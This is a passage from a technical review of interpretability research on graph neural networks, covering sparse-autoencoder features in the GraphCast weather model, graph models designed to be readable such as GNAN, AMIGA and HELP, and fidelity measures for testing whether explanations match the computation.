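This is good evidence that the feature influences how strong a storm GraphCast predicts, but weaker evidence that it represents a hurricane in a physically complete way. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility of self-repair, in which later layers correct for a disturbance in an earlier one. Eight layers follow the intervention, and they could have produced the balance in the output.

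### Balance through the layers

A study of unmodified forecasts makes this possibility more plausible. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, turned the vectors at each layer of GraphCast into weather maps. GraphCast's decoder is designed for vectors from the last layer and produces nonsense from earlier ones, because the directions that represent a given property change with depth. So they trained a translator for each layer, which multiplies a node's vector by a matrix and adds a constant to make the result resemble the node's final vector. They then applied the decoder to the translated vectors.

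The forecasts improved with every layer. Early layers made broad corrections, and later ones made smaller adjustments at finer scales. At scales above about 1,000 km, the wind was close to balance with the pressure field from the beginning. At smaller scales, two measures of imbalance fell by about 30% through the network. Much of a hurricane's structure is at these smaller scales, where GraphCast's later layers already bring wind and pressure closer to balance in ordinary forecasts. They may well do the same after someone scales a feature at layer 8.

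The maps also suggest that much of the forecast exists before any message passing on the mesh. For most variables, forecasts made from the vectors at the start of the processor already had errors 30 to 70% as large as those of a forecast that assumes no change in the weather. For the temperature near the ground, the predicted changes correlated at 0.94 with those of the full model. Beylich and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the encoder and decoder. Some of it may come from the translator, though, since it was trained to predict the final vector and could learn regular patterns such as the daily rise in temperature. Like a probe, the method may extract more from a layer than the network has computed by that point.

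### Features for convection and rotation

MacMillan and Ouellette compared each altered forecast with the original, but not with forecasts in which they had scaled an unrelated feature. Gu and Last (2026) added such controls in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*. They used the same SAE and selected features by the weather where each one fired. Feature 2401 fired where air was rising unusually strongly, a sign of deep convection, and feature 3316 fired where air near the surface was rotating. Gu and Last stress that these labels are statistical. To guard against chance matches, they rotated each feature's pattern around the globe 127 times and kept a label only if the true alignment stood out from the rotated ones.

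Their intervention changes only the part of an activation that exceeds its usual level at that place and season:

new a = a + (α − 1) · max(a − a(normal), 0).

If a feature's activation is 5 and its normal level is 1, α = 0 lowers the activation to 1 and α = 2 raises it to 9. The intervention covered the area within 1,500 km of seven rapidly intensifying storms, at every step of a four-day forecast. Resetting the convection feature to its normal level reduced the storms' predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and resetting the rotation feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Resetting control features that were active about as often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa.

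The control is less demanding than it seems because the control features were only about 2% as active as the convection features inside the storms. Scaling a feature that is barely active changes little, so an effect near zero was almost guaranteed. A fairer test would change the vectors by an equal amount in an irrelevant direction. Gu and Last tested five random directions matched in size, but only for a group of three convection features, and the paper gives no figures for the outcome.

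GraphCast tends to predict too little intensification in such storms, so amplifying the features might improve its forecasts. When the best α was chosen for each storm after the fact, amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, and amplifying the rotation feature by 42%. A forecaster could not choose α that way, so Gu and Last also chose it for each storm from the other six. They compared the results with a bias correction, which adds the average error of the other six forecasts to the predicted pressure. The table gives the errors in hPa.

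| Forecast | Ida | Haishen | Haiyan | Median of seven storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 8.9 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| convection feature amplified | 7.4 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| rotation feature amplified | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| bias correction | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The gain from the convection feature disappears, while the gain from the rotation feature remains but is no larger than that of the bias correction. These errors are also measured against ERA5, whose coarse resolution makes its minimum pressures for these storms more than 40 hPa too high. The interventions are not yet a competitive way to improve forecasts, but the variation in their effects between storms is interesting evidence about mechanism. Doubling the excess of the convection feature cut the error for Ida by 41%, raised it for Haishen by 44%, and changed it for Patricia by only 1%. The storms differ in their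 starting errors and in how strongly the feature fires, but the feature's effect probably also depends on what else is active.

In another experiment on Ida, Gu and Last doubled the excess of groups of three features. After 48 hours, the total activation of the cyclone feature 3243 had risen by about 42% with the convection group and 65% with the rotation group, although neither group included it. All of these features are read at layer 8, so none can feed into another within a single step. The influence has to pass through the forecast. Amplifying the group produces a stronger storm, that storm becomes part of the next input, and the cyclone feature responds to it. The result therefore does not identify a connection between the features inside the network.

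### Features tied to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette noticed that some of GraphCast's features follow the pattern of the mesh and have no obvious connection to the weather. They called these features grid-locked and suspected that the cause was the uneven mesh, in which nodes from the early, coarse stages have more and longer edges.

Gu and Last tested this by rotating the input weather around the globe by five different angles. A feature that responds to weather should move with it, while a grid-locked feature should stay in place. Six features stayed in place at every angle. Zeroing one of them raised the two-day forecast error for the height at which pressure drops to 500 hPa, a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Zeroing a feature with similar coverage and a fixed pattern over land made almost no difference. Many of the other grid-locked features,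 especially those active at fewer nodes, also had smaller effects.

Gu and Last conclude that a feature can matter causally without having any physical meaning. Their result supports this for the effect of setting the feature to 0, but it does not show what the feature does. If the feature has nearly the same value at the same nodes in every forecast, later layers will have learned to expect that constant. Removing it would then cause errors even if it carried no information about the day's weather. The control features had similar coverage and connections, but Gu and Last do not say that their activations were as strong. Replacing the feature with its average value at each node, instead of with 0, would help test this explanation. If the forecasts hardly changed, later layers would need only the constant.

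An explanation of a forecast that listed only the features meteorologists recognise would leave out at least one that the network depends on.

### Several features for one storm

Feature 3243 came from a single SAE, and another training run might have divided the same vectors differently. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs from different random starting points at each of the 16 layers, 80 in all. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, recorded at 2,115 points in time.

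They scored every feature on three attributes of a cyclone. To express how widely each attribute is spread over the dictionary, they divided each feature's score by the total to get a share p, and calculated an effective number of features,

N = 1 / Σ p².

If one feature has the whole score, N is 1, and if four features have equal scores and the rest have none, N is 4. For their main SAE at layer 8 the results were:

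| Attribute | What gives a feature a high score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| position | it is active at the nodes that cyclones cover | 18.5 |
| intensity | its peak activation in a storm, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is close to the storm's rescaled drop in pressure | 703.1 |
| pressure structure | its activation is higher where pressure is further below normal | 59.5 |

The effective numbers are not reliable counts of the features that encode position and intensity. For position, the best feature scored 0.512 and the next three 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. Those four have an effective number of 3.1, and the rise to 18.5 comes from thousands of features with low scores. The figure for intensity, about 700, is even harder to interpret. A feature counts in proportion to how much better it matches the storms' intensities than a feature that never fires. A feature that peaked at about 0.25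 in every storm would score well, because typical storms have rescaled intensities near that value, but it would not distinguish strong storms from weak ones.

Position and pressure structure overlapped in a smaller set of features, with an effective number of 4.4. Liu and colleagues describe the attributes as partly bundled, meaning that each attribute involves more than one feature and the attributes share some features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) found a similar mixture among the neurons of a smaller GraphCast. They looked for the combinations of neurons that varied most within a chosen region. One combination followed mid-latitude troughs, another followed humidity, and several of the same neurons contributed strongly to both.

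The features differed between SAEs. Among the five SAEs at layer 8, the best position score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and in one of them, different features best tracked position and pressure structure. But in every SAE and at every layer, the information about position was spread across several features, and the best of them also matched the pressure structure to some degree. Feature numbers don't correspond across studies either. Feature 1710 tracks Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary, while the feature with that number in Liu and colleagues' dictionary ranks second for cyclone position.

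Scaling "the cyclone feature" therefore means choosing one direction among several. Another SAE might give a somewhat different direction, and the features that aren't scaled still carry some of the information about the storm. So even if scaling one feature has little effect, the network may still use what that feature represents, for the same reason that ablating one motif in the "or" network changes nothing.

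Liu and colleagues also compared each layer's best position feature with the cyclone's location six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the present position at least as well as the future one. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the future position better, and the same change happened for pressure structure from layer 9. This fits Beylich and colleagues' picture of a forecast that forms gradually. It also means features labeled "cyclone" in different layers can refer to different times. These results are correlational, and Liu and colleagues say that finding out whether GraphCast uses these features would require interventions.

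### Influence without a route

Feature 3243 passes the causal test that Barez and colleagues call steering, which means pushing activations along a feature's direction. The test does not reveal which other features have to be present for it to work, as a toy case makes clear. Let c be the strength of a cyclone feature and w the strength of a second feature, perhaps for convection. One network predicts a storm intensity of 2c and another predicts c × w. On a storm with c = 1 and w = 2, they respond as follows:

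| Change | Intensity as 2c | Intensity as c × w |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| c raised by 10% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| c halved | 1 | 1 |
| w halved | 2 | 1 |
| c raised by 10% and w halved | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Scaling c on this storm cannot distinguish the two networks, because they respond identically at every value of c. Either network could produce a smooth curve like the one for Ida. Testing a storm with a different value of w would help distinguish them, as would changing w directly.

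In a preliminary experiment, Gu and Last tested whether grid-locked features carry the effects of a storm to distant regions. If so, removing one should weaken the distant effects of amplifying the rotation feature. They removed grid-locked feature 2954, and the effects of amplification hardly changed. Gu and Last were in essence measuring the interaction between two internal features, and it was close to zero. They tested one pair out of the 8.4 million in a dictionary of 4,096 features.

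The route from the feature to the output is also unknown. After layer 8, the change could travel through the node vectors or the edge vectors, and through one later feature or hundreds. MacMillan and Ouellette's SAE covers only the node vectors, and they acknowledge that a fuller account would include the edges. From the second forecast step on, the input also carries the change. To test a route, a researcher could scale feature 3243 while holding a later feature at its value in the unmodified forecast. If the storm no longer strengthened, the effect would depend on that later feature. None of these studies reports such an experiment. The SAEs that Liu and colleagues trained at all 16 layers might supply the features needed, but each SAE has its own dictionary, and nothing yet links the features of one layer to those of the next.

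*Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) studies SONNY, a weather model that is a transformer rather than a message-passing GNN. Cheon's sparse autoencoder replaces the fixed activation cut-off with a curve learned separately for each feature. One feature responded to European heatwaves, and adding its direction to the last layer's vectors warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 degrees on average, with the warming concentrated in the west. According to the abstract, steering also confirmed a typhoon feature, but the paper reports steering experiments only for the heatwave feature.

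Cheon then presents a circuit for the heatwave feature. Over 500 days, one first-layer feature correlates with it at 0.90 and another at −0.90, and he interprets the first as exciting it and the second as inhibiting it. The days came from two whole years, so all three features may follow the seasons, which would produce strong correlations even if no weight in the network connected them. The paper doesn't test the circuit directly by suppressing the positively correlated feature on a hot day and checking whether the heatwave feature weakens.

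Steering gives only limited evidence of how a model works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer and the strength, and that it can change visible behaviour without changing the underlying computation. Such work on weather models is also recent. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026), which steers an air pollution model, notes that these techniques had rarely been applied to weather or climate models.

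MacMillan and Ouellette call the cyclone feature a building block for circuits that others might trace. They don't claim to have explained how GraphCast predicts a hurricane, and they leave it to future research to study how features interact to produce a forecast. They also suggest training models with sparse weights so that the computation is readable from the start.

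## Networks built so that the combination can be read

Researchers can restrict a network's form before training so that a person can see how it combines features, instead of analysing the network once it is finished. Some restrictions rule out certain combinations, while others only discourage them. How much accuracy the network loses depends on whether the task needs those combinations.

### One curve for each attribute

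An additive model gives every input attribute its own function and adds up the results. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extended this idea to graphs. Their network, GNAN, computes a graph's score as

score = Σ f(k, x(j, k)) · ρ(d(i, j)) / n(i, j), summed over all nodes i and j and all attributes k.

Here x(j, k) is the value of attribute k at node j, d(i, j) is the number of steps from i to j, and n(i, j) is the number of nodes at distance d(i, j) from i. Training fits one curve f for each attribute and one curve ρ for distance.

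In a chain of three atoms with one nitrogen, let f be 1 for nitrogen and 0 for other atoms, and let ρ be 1 at distance 0, ½ at distance 1 and 0 beyond that. A nitrogen in the middle adds 1 through itself and ½ through each neighbour, for a total of 2. A nitrogen at the end adds 1 through itself and ¼ through the middle atom, which averages over its two neighbours, for a total of 1.25.

Each atom therefore contributes a value for its type times a weight for its position, regardless of the other atoms' types. A nitrogen bonded to two oxygens contributes as much as one bonded to two carbons in the same position, so GNAN can only add the separate contributions of a nitro group's nitrogen and two oxygens, rather than treat the group as a unit.

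In return, the whole model is easy to display. For Mutagenicity, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show it in a single figure, with one distance curve, a value for each of 14 atom types, and a constant. Calcium, sodium and lithium raise the score, while nitrogen and phosphorus lower it slightly.

Reddy, Saketh and Chandran (2025), in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*, replace GNAN's small neural networks with sums of cosine waves. Their model, G-NAMRFF, first mixes each attribute with its values at nearby nodes, using learned weights for each number of steps. It then applies a curve to the mixed value x:

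g(k, x) = √(2/M) · Σ w(k, m) · cos(2π · a(m) · x + b(m)), summed over M waves.

The model draws the frequencies a and shifts b at random and learns only the weights w and the mixing weights. With 100 attributes and 100 waves, it learns about 10,000 parameters, compared with about 1.7 million for GNAN. Because G-NAMRFF applies the curve after the mixing, it can respond differently to two nearby oxygen atoms than to one. It still only adds the results for different attributes, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this overlooks relationships between them.

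### Why a sum can't express "exactly one"

Suppose a graph is positive if it contains a triangle or a hexagon but not both. As before, t is 1 if the graph contains a triangle and 0 if not, h is the same for a hexagon, and a score above 0 means positive.

| t | h | "and": t + h − 1.5 | "or": t + h − 0.5 | "exactly one": t + h − 2th − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
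| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The last column needs the product th, which an additive score p(t) + q(h) can't replace, whatever curves p and q are. For "exactly one", p(1) + q(0) and p(0) + q(1) must both be positive, so their total is positive. But p(0) + q(0) and p(1) + q(1) must not be positive, so their total can't be positive. This is a contradiction, because both totals equal p(0) + p(1) + q(0) + q(1).

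The result depends on the model's input. If a single attribute gives the number of different motifs present, one curve that rises at 1 and falls again at 2 solves the problem. In that case, the count already combines the motifs before the model runs, and the curve only maps that count to a prediction.

A model that adds up contributions over nodes has difficulty representing even "and" unless something limits the total for each motif. Without a limit, the score grows with every copy of a motif, so two triangles count as much as a triangle and a hexagon.

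### Putting some interactions back

GNAN also uses only distances between nodes to represent a graph's structure, as Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*. They give the example of two graphs, each with six identical nodes. In both graphs, every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance 2, so GNAN gives them the same score, although only one contains triangles.

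Their own model, AMIGA, counts motifs directly. It searches the training graphs for small subgraphs that occur more often than in randomly rewired versions of those graphs. Its score is

score = β + Σ [ F(x) + S(c) + A(x) · B(c) ], summed over all nodes,

where x stands for a node's attributes and c for the number of copies of each motif that contain it. Each of the four functions is itself a sum of curves in one variable. The product lets the effect of a motif depend on the atom. For one molecule, the attributes contributed −0.70, the motifs 0.12 and the interactions −2.25. With the constant of 0.67, this gives the exact score of −2.16. Most of the interaction total came from three bromine atoms in the same kind of motif, at −0.64 each.

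Such numbers are meaningful only if the model has a fixed reference point. In GNAN, doubling every f and halving ρ changes the curves without changing any prediction. AMIGA shifts its curves so that each averages zero over the training data, which makes the division into attributes, motifs and interactions unique. An interaction can still be divided among individual attribute-motif pairs in more than one way.

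AMIGA multiplies attributes by motifs, but never one motif by another. If all nodes have the same attributes, its score is again a sum of separate terms for each motif, so it can't compute "exactly one" from triangle and hexagon counts. It includes only the interactions its designers expected to matter.

### Decision trees inside message passing

A decision tree can determine whether a graph contains exactly one of two motifs, a triangle or a hexagon, with three tests. The first test checks for a triangle, and a second test on each branch checks for a hexagon. Trees can express any combination of yes-or-no features, but they may need to be very large. For example, a tree that checks whether an odd number of ten motifs is present needs 1,023 tests.

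Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, built a GNN out of such trees. Every node is in one of a few states, ten at most in their experiments, instead of having a vector of arbitrary numbers. In each layer, a tree chooses the node's next state by asking three kinds of question:

- Is the node in state s?
- Does it have more than y neighbours in state s?
- Does it have more neighbours in state s than in state t?

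Detecting a nitro group would need two tests: whether a node is in the state "nitrogen", and whether more than one of its neighbours is in the state "oxygen". A final decision tree makes the prediction from the number of nodes in each state.

Gradient descent can't train trees directly, so Müller and colleagues first train a network with small neural networks in place of the trees. They record the inputs and outputs of each small network, fit a tree to them, and replace the small network with the tree. Then they remove any test they can without lowering accuracy on held-out data. On the PROTEINS dataset, this reduced the trees from 206 tests to about 9.

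The trees show how the model solves each task, and some of its methods may not be what its designers intended. On PROTEINS, the final tree counts nodes of certain types and doesn't use their connections. On a dataset of cycles attached to a binary tree, the model identifies cycle nodes by whether their neighbours have exactly two neighbours. It does this after two layers, before any node could have received information from the whole cycle. Müller and colleagues also note that every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, so the presence of one can't explain why labels differ. They found a simple rule for MUTAG, based on numbers of neighbours, that reached 89% accuracy.

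Other designs drop message passing or express it entirely in logical rules. *TREE-G* (2022) applies decision trees directly to graphs and often outperforms GNNs, but its reported gains come from ensembles, so a person has to read many trees to follow one prediction. According to Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, Ragno and colleagues built GNN layers in 2025 that express decisions as logical rules, but the formulas can become long and deeply nested on complex tasks.

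### Concepts as a layer of the network

GCExplainer looks for concepts by clustering the vectors of a trained network. In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) made this step part of the network. Their concept encoder module turns a node's final vector into scores between 0 and 1. Rounding the scores gives a code such as (0, 1), and all nodes with the same code belong to the same concept. With m scores there are up to 2^m codes, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of concepts in advance. A readout designed to yield logical formulas then predicts the label from the scores.

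A person can also correct a concept by hand. If the code for grid nodes is (0, 1) and the code for circle nodes is (1, 1), someone who notices that a misclassified node is in a circle can set its scores to (1, 1) and run the readout again. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, fewer than ten such corrections raised accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points.

*Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (Jürß, Magister and colleagues, 2023) presents HELP, a network designed to show how small concepts combine into larger ones. HELP runs a few layers of message passing, clusters the node vectors, and merges neighbouring nodes from the same cluster into one new node. It then repeats the process on the smaller graph. For example, a nitro group can become a single node, and two separate nitro groups in a molecule would remain two nodes.

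Merging also lets HELP distinguish two separate triangles from a hexagon, which plain message passing can't do. All the nodes fall into one cluster, so merging turns the two triangles into two nodes and the hexagon into one. On a dataset that required telling one ring from two, HELP was always correct, while an ordinary GCN reached 53.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

HELP lets a user see which groups it forms, for example that a ring and a nitro group each became one node. Each new node's vector is the average of the vectors of the nodes it replaced. Ordinary message-passing layers then process these vectors further, and the user cannot see what those layers compute from them.

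### When a concept carries more than its name

A prediction made from named concepts can still depend on information that is missing from the names. In the concept encoder module, the rounded code defines the concept, but the readout receives the unrounded scores. Suppose two nodes have scores of 0.55 and 0.95 for the concept "nitro group". Both scores round to 1, so both nodes are labelled "nitro group". If the network has learned to give higher scores to nitro groups on aromatic rings, the readout can use that difference, but the formula "mutagenic if there is a nitro group" would not include it.

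Averaging over a graph adds to the ambiguity. An average of 0.5 could come from a score of 0.5 at every node, or from 1 at half the nodes and 0 at the others. *SHARCS* (2023) raises the related objection that pooling can give two graphs the same graph concept even though they contain different node concepts.

One reply is to let only discrete values through, which limits how much hidden information can pass. *SHARCS* pushes each node towards a single concept and adds up how often each concept occurs. In Müller and colleagues' trees, a node with ten possible states can pass on at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, per layer. However, using discrete values doesn't make the concepts' names correct. On one synthetic dataset, HELP's discrete concepts were enough to predict every label, but one of them included both the centre of a house and part of a pentagon, so any single name for it would be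 wrong for some of its nodes.

Another reply is to measure how much the named concepts can explain. Jürß and colleagues trained a decision tree on only the list of first-level concepts in each Mutagenicity graph. The tree was 73.7% accurate, compared with 77.0% for HELP. The difference could come from information hidden in the vectors or from how the concepts connect, which the list leaves out. A more direct test would replace each merged node's vector with the average for its concept and run the rest of the network. If accuracy stayed the same, the network's predictions would depend little on anything else in the vectors.

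### Few connections instead of a fixed form

Sparse training allows any kind of combination. An L1 penalty, like the one on the shortest-path network in *MINAR*, grows with the size of each weight, so training keeps only the connections that lower the error by more than they add to the penalty.

A sparse network can compute "exactly one" with five connections:

t + h − 2 · ReLU(t + h − 1).

Two connections carry t and h to the output, two more carry them to a hidden neuron, and one connects that neuron to the output with a weight of −2. The absolute values of the weights add up to 6. A network that just computed t + h would have a total of only 2, but it would be wrong on graphs with both motifs.

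The penalty can therefore remove a rare exception that the architecture allows. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 times the total of the absolute weights, and the extra connections have absolute weights totalling 4, so they add 0.04. If 1% of the graphs contain both motifs and each mistake adds 3 to the loss, ignoring the exception adds only 0.03 to the average loss, and training would favour the simpler rule. A sparse network excludes "exactly one" only when the extra connections would add more to the penalty than they remove from the average loss, whereas an additive model excludes it on any data.

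The shortest-path network stayed accurate despite the penalty, but a compact algorithm can solve that task. The labels of real molecules may not follow such a short rule, in which case a heavy penalty could remove connections needed for accurate predictions.

### What the restrictions cost in accuracy

An October 2026 study by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compares additive and ordinary GNNs on the same data. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. PTC-MR, like NCI1, is a set of chemical compounds.

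| Dataset | Best ordinary GNN | AMIGA | GNAN | G-NAMRFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| NCI1 | 0.868 | 0.768 | 0.651 | 0.734 |
| PROTEINS | 0.811 | 0.733 | 0.821 | 0.786 |
| PTC-MR | 0.593 | 0.574 | 0.501 | 0.555 |

AMIGA does much better than GNAN on Mutagenicity and NCI1, which suggests that motifs and their interactions with atoms matter for those datasets. On PROTEINS, GNAN beats every other model. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that counting nodes is enough for that dataset, since restricting the combinations a model can use hurts performance little when the task doesn't need the excluded ones.

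The gap can be much larger when the target is a number. For one property of the molecules in QM9, a standard chemistry dataset, the average error was 0.44 for GIN, 2.66 for GNAN and 3.35 for AMIGA. But on BA-Reg 1, a synthetic task, AMIGA had a much lower error than GIN (4.2 versus 108.4), presumably because AMIGA receives the motif counts that an ordinary GNN would have to compute.

Earlier papers reported smaller losses. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that GNAN is on par with ordinary GNNs, and Reddy and colleagues say that G-NAMRFF matches or exceeds them. On Mutagenicity, the papers give these accuracies (in %):

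| Model | Its accuracy | Ordinary GNN in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| GNAN | 72.2 | 73.1 (graph transformer) |
| G-NAMRFF | 71.7 | 75.7 (GCN) |
| HELP | 77.0 | 80.5 (GCN) |
| DT+GNN, pruned | 74 | 81 (GIN) |

GNAN has the smallest gap, but it was also compared with the weakest baselines. GIN reached only 69.4% in Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' experiments, compared with 81% in Müller and colleagues'. The papers use different data splits, but such a large difference suggests that weak baselines account for part of GNAN's apparent parity. Comparisons can also understate GNAN's performance. Reddy and colleagues measured 59.6% for GNAN on PROTEINS, where its own paper reports 73.2%. Their claim for G-NAMRFF also conflicts with their results on a large network of products, where G-NAMRFF reached 72.1% and the best ordinary GNN reached 79.5%.

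### A readable model explains itself

Someone who uses one of these models to make decisions can inspect the computation behind each decision, at least in the parts of the model that are restricted to be readable. If an ordinary GNN makes the decisions, the readable model is only a substitute and may not match what the GNN does, which is also true of a rule fitted after training.

Müller and colleagues' final trees describe their own predictions exactly but only approximate the network they came from. Fitting trees to the trained network lowered accuracy on Mutagenicity from 79% to 75%, so those trees and the network must disagree on at least 4% of the molecules. The final trees are 74% accurate.

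The additive models also differ on nitrogen. It slightly lowers the mutagenicity score in GNAN but is among the atoms that raise it most in G-NAMRFF. In the molecule that Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues analyze, a nitrogen atom contributes −0.40 to AMIGA's score through its type. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the three models measure contributions from different reference points. Opposite signs can also arise when atoms tend to occur together. If one model gives nitrogen +1 and oxygen 0, and another gives nitrogen −1 and oxygen +1, both score a nitro group at 1, but they score an amino group differently because it has a nitrogen and no oxygen. Neither set of values would show how a separately trained GIN uses nitrogen.

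## Testing whether an explanation matches the computation

An explanation of a trained GNN can be plausible but wrong, so researchers test it by changing the parts of the graph or network it names and measuring the effect on the output. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines the conditions a perfect explanation would meet. An explanation that is part of the input graph is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output. An explanation that is both is strictly faithful.

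People often judge an explanation faithful because it seems plausible, matches the motif planted by the dataset's designers, or gives the same labels as the network (which the rule-extraction papers call "fidelity"). These conditions are weaker than faithfulness. The rule "grid and house" met all three on the Grid-House dataset, although the network may only have been counting squares.

Strict faithfulness is too demanding a standard for most GNNs. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a GNN never gives the same vector to different inputs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph, because every atom and bond shifts the class probabilities at least slightly. That explanation is useless because it is the same whatever the network has learned. Practical tests make only some of the possible changes to the graph and measure how much the output changes.

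### Two fidelity scores and their combination

The usual measures, as *GraphFramEx* defines them, compare the network's prediction on each of N graphs with its prediction after a cut:

fid+ = 1 − (1/N) · Σ 1[prediction without the explanation = original prediction]

fid− = 1 − (1/N) · Σ 1[prediction from the explanation alone = original prediction]

Here 1[...] is 1 if the two predictions are equal and 0 if not. Fid+ is therefore the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, and a high value means that the explanation is necessary. Fid− is the share that change when only the explanation is left, and a low value means that it is sufficient. *GraphFramEx* (2022) combines them in the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean:

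score = (w₊ + w₋) / ( w₊ / fid+ + w₋ / (1 − fid−) ).

Suppose removing the explanation changes 80 of 100 predictions, and keeping only the explanation changes 10. Then fid+ is 0.8 and fid− is 0.1, and with equal weights the score is 2 / (1/0.8 + 1/0.9), or about 0.85. This is the harmonic mean of fid+ and 1 − fid−, which stays close to the lower of the two. An explanation with a fid+ of 1 and a fid− of 0.9 scores about 0.18, while the ordinary average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55.

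A second version, used in *GInX-Eval* (2023), compares predictions with the true labels and counts the graphs on which the network goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With two classes, it gives the same numbers as the first, since every changed prediction changes whether the network is right. The formulas printed in *MINAR* appear to reverse the comparison, which would give a perfect circuit the worst scores. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes fid+ first as the effect of removing the important part, and then as how well that part preserves the prediction.

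An explanation can get a perfect characterization score without showing how the network combines features. For example, if a graph contains a triangle and a hexagon, an explanation consisting of both motifs scores 1 for the "and" network and the "or" network alike, because removing both motifs changes each network's prediction and keeping both preserves it. Removing one motif at a time would distinguish the two networks, but fid+ removes the whole explanation at once.

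Large explanations also have an advantage. An explanation that includes the whole graph always has a fid− of 0, and its fid+ is 1 whenever the network labels that graph differently from an empty one. So the scores are only worth comparing between explanations of similar size.

### Cuts that leave unfamiliar graphs

Deleting part of a graph can change the prediction by removing evidence or by leaving a graph unlike any in the training data. In the BA-2Motifs dataset, every graph has a random background with either a house or a ring of five nodes attached. Deleting the edge shared by a house's square and roof leaves a five-node ring, so an accurate network should change its prediction. Deleting the entire house leaves only background, which belongs to neither class. The network still has to output one of the two classes, and it may well output the original one. The single edge could then get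 a higher fid+ than the complete house.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar failure on this dataset. The experiment treated the planted motif as the correct explanation and left more and more of its edges out of the explanation. Fid+ should have fallen steadily, but it rose at first, and in one series it was highest when half of the correct edges were missing. The paper proposes deleting random subsets of the explanation's edges and averaging the effects, which keeps the test graphs closer to the originals. The new score fell as the explanation got worse, which is encouraging, but "correct" here still means the planted motif, which the network may not have used.

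Azzolin and colleagues also test sufficiency by keeping the explanation and replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph from the dataset, so the explanation is not left as a bare fragment. Both pieces come from real examples, though the way they are joined may be new.

### Motifs the network does not use

A planted motif determines the correct label, but the network doesn't have to use it. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) examined how this affects benchmarks for explanations. According to a summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), one problem is that a network can predict one class by default and detect only the other class's motif. For example, suppose the network's score for "house" minus its score for "ring" is 5h − 2, where h is 1 if the graph contains a house and 0 if not. On a graph with a ring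 and no house, the difference is −2, so the network correctly predicts "ring", but no part of the ring contributed to that prediction. An explanation method that highlights the ring would score well on the benchmark but misrepresent how the network made its prediction.

Müller and colleagues found that their network of decision trees gave correct explanations for houses but not for cycles, because its prediction for cycles came from a constant. This kind of error is easy to check for in a network made of small trees but hard to notice in an ordinary GNN.

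Part of a motif may also be enough to identify it. The network can then ignore the rest, and a faithful explanation will look incomplete next to the full planted motif. If the network has learned the task badly, an explanation could also miss the motif because the network doesn't use it, rather than because the explanation method failed.

Finally, an explanation method can find the motif without examining the network, for instance by choosing the nearest neighbours. *GraphFramEx* includes PageRank, which ranks nodes by their links and ignores the trained weights. PageRank scored best on the planted-motif datasets but not on real graphs, so a high score on the planted ones is weak evidence that a method examines the network.

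Better datasets solve part of this problem. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents ShapeGGen, a generator designed to avoid redundant and trivially recoverable explanations, but it can't determine which rule a network will learn. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a network to have a known fault. Their MixMotif dataset let them make each motif tend to appear on a particular type of background, so the network could learn to use the background as a shortcut. A good explanation of the biased network should reveal that shortcut, even if it looks implausible. They found that PGExplainer, which GLGExplainer uses for its local explanations, gave spurious explanations, especially when the network was biased.

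### Measures that disagree

Azzolin and colleagues show that an explanation can be almost perfectly faithful by one measure and as unfaithful as possible by another, depending on which changes to the graph each measure allows. They also used two tests to compare three networks that produce their own explanations, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, on a synthetic dataset. One test replaced the part of the graph outside the explanation or deleted random edges from it, and the other only deleted a fixed number of edges from that part. The table gives sufficiency on a scale where 100 is best, averaged over five training runs.

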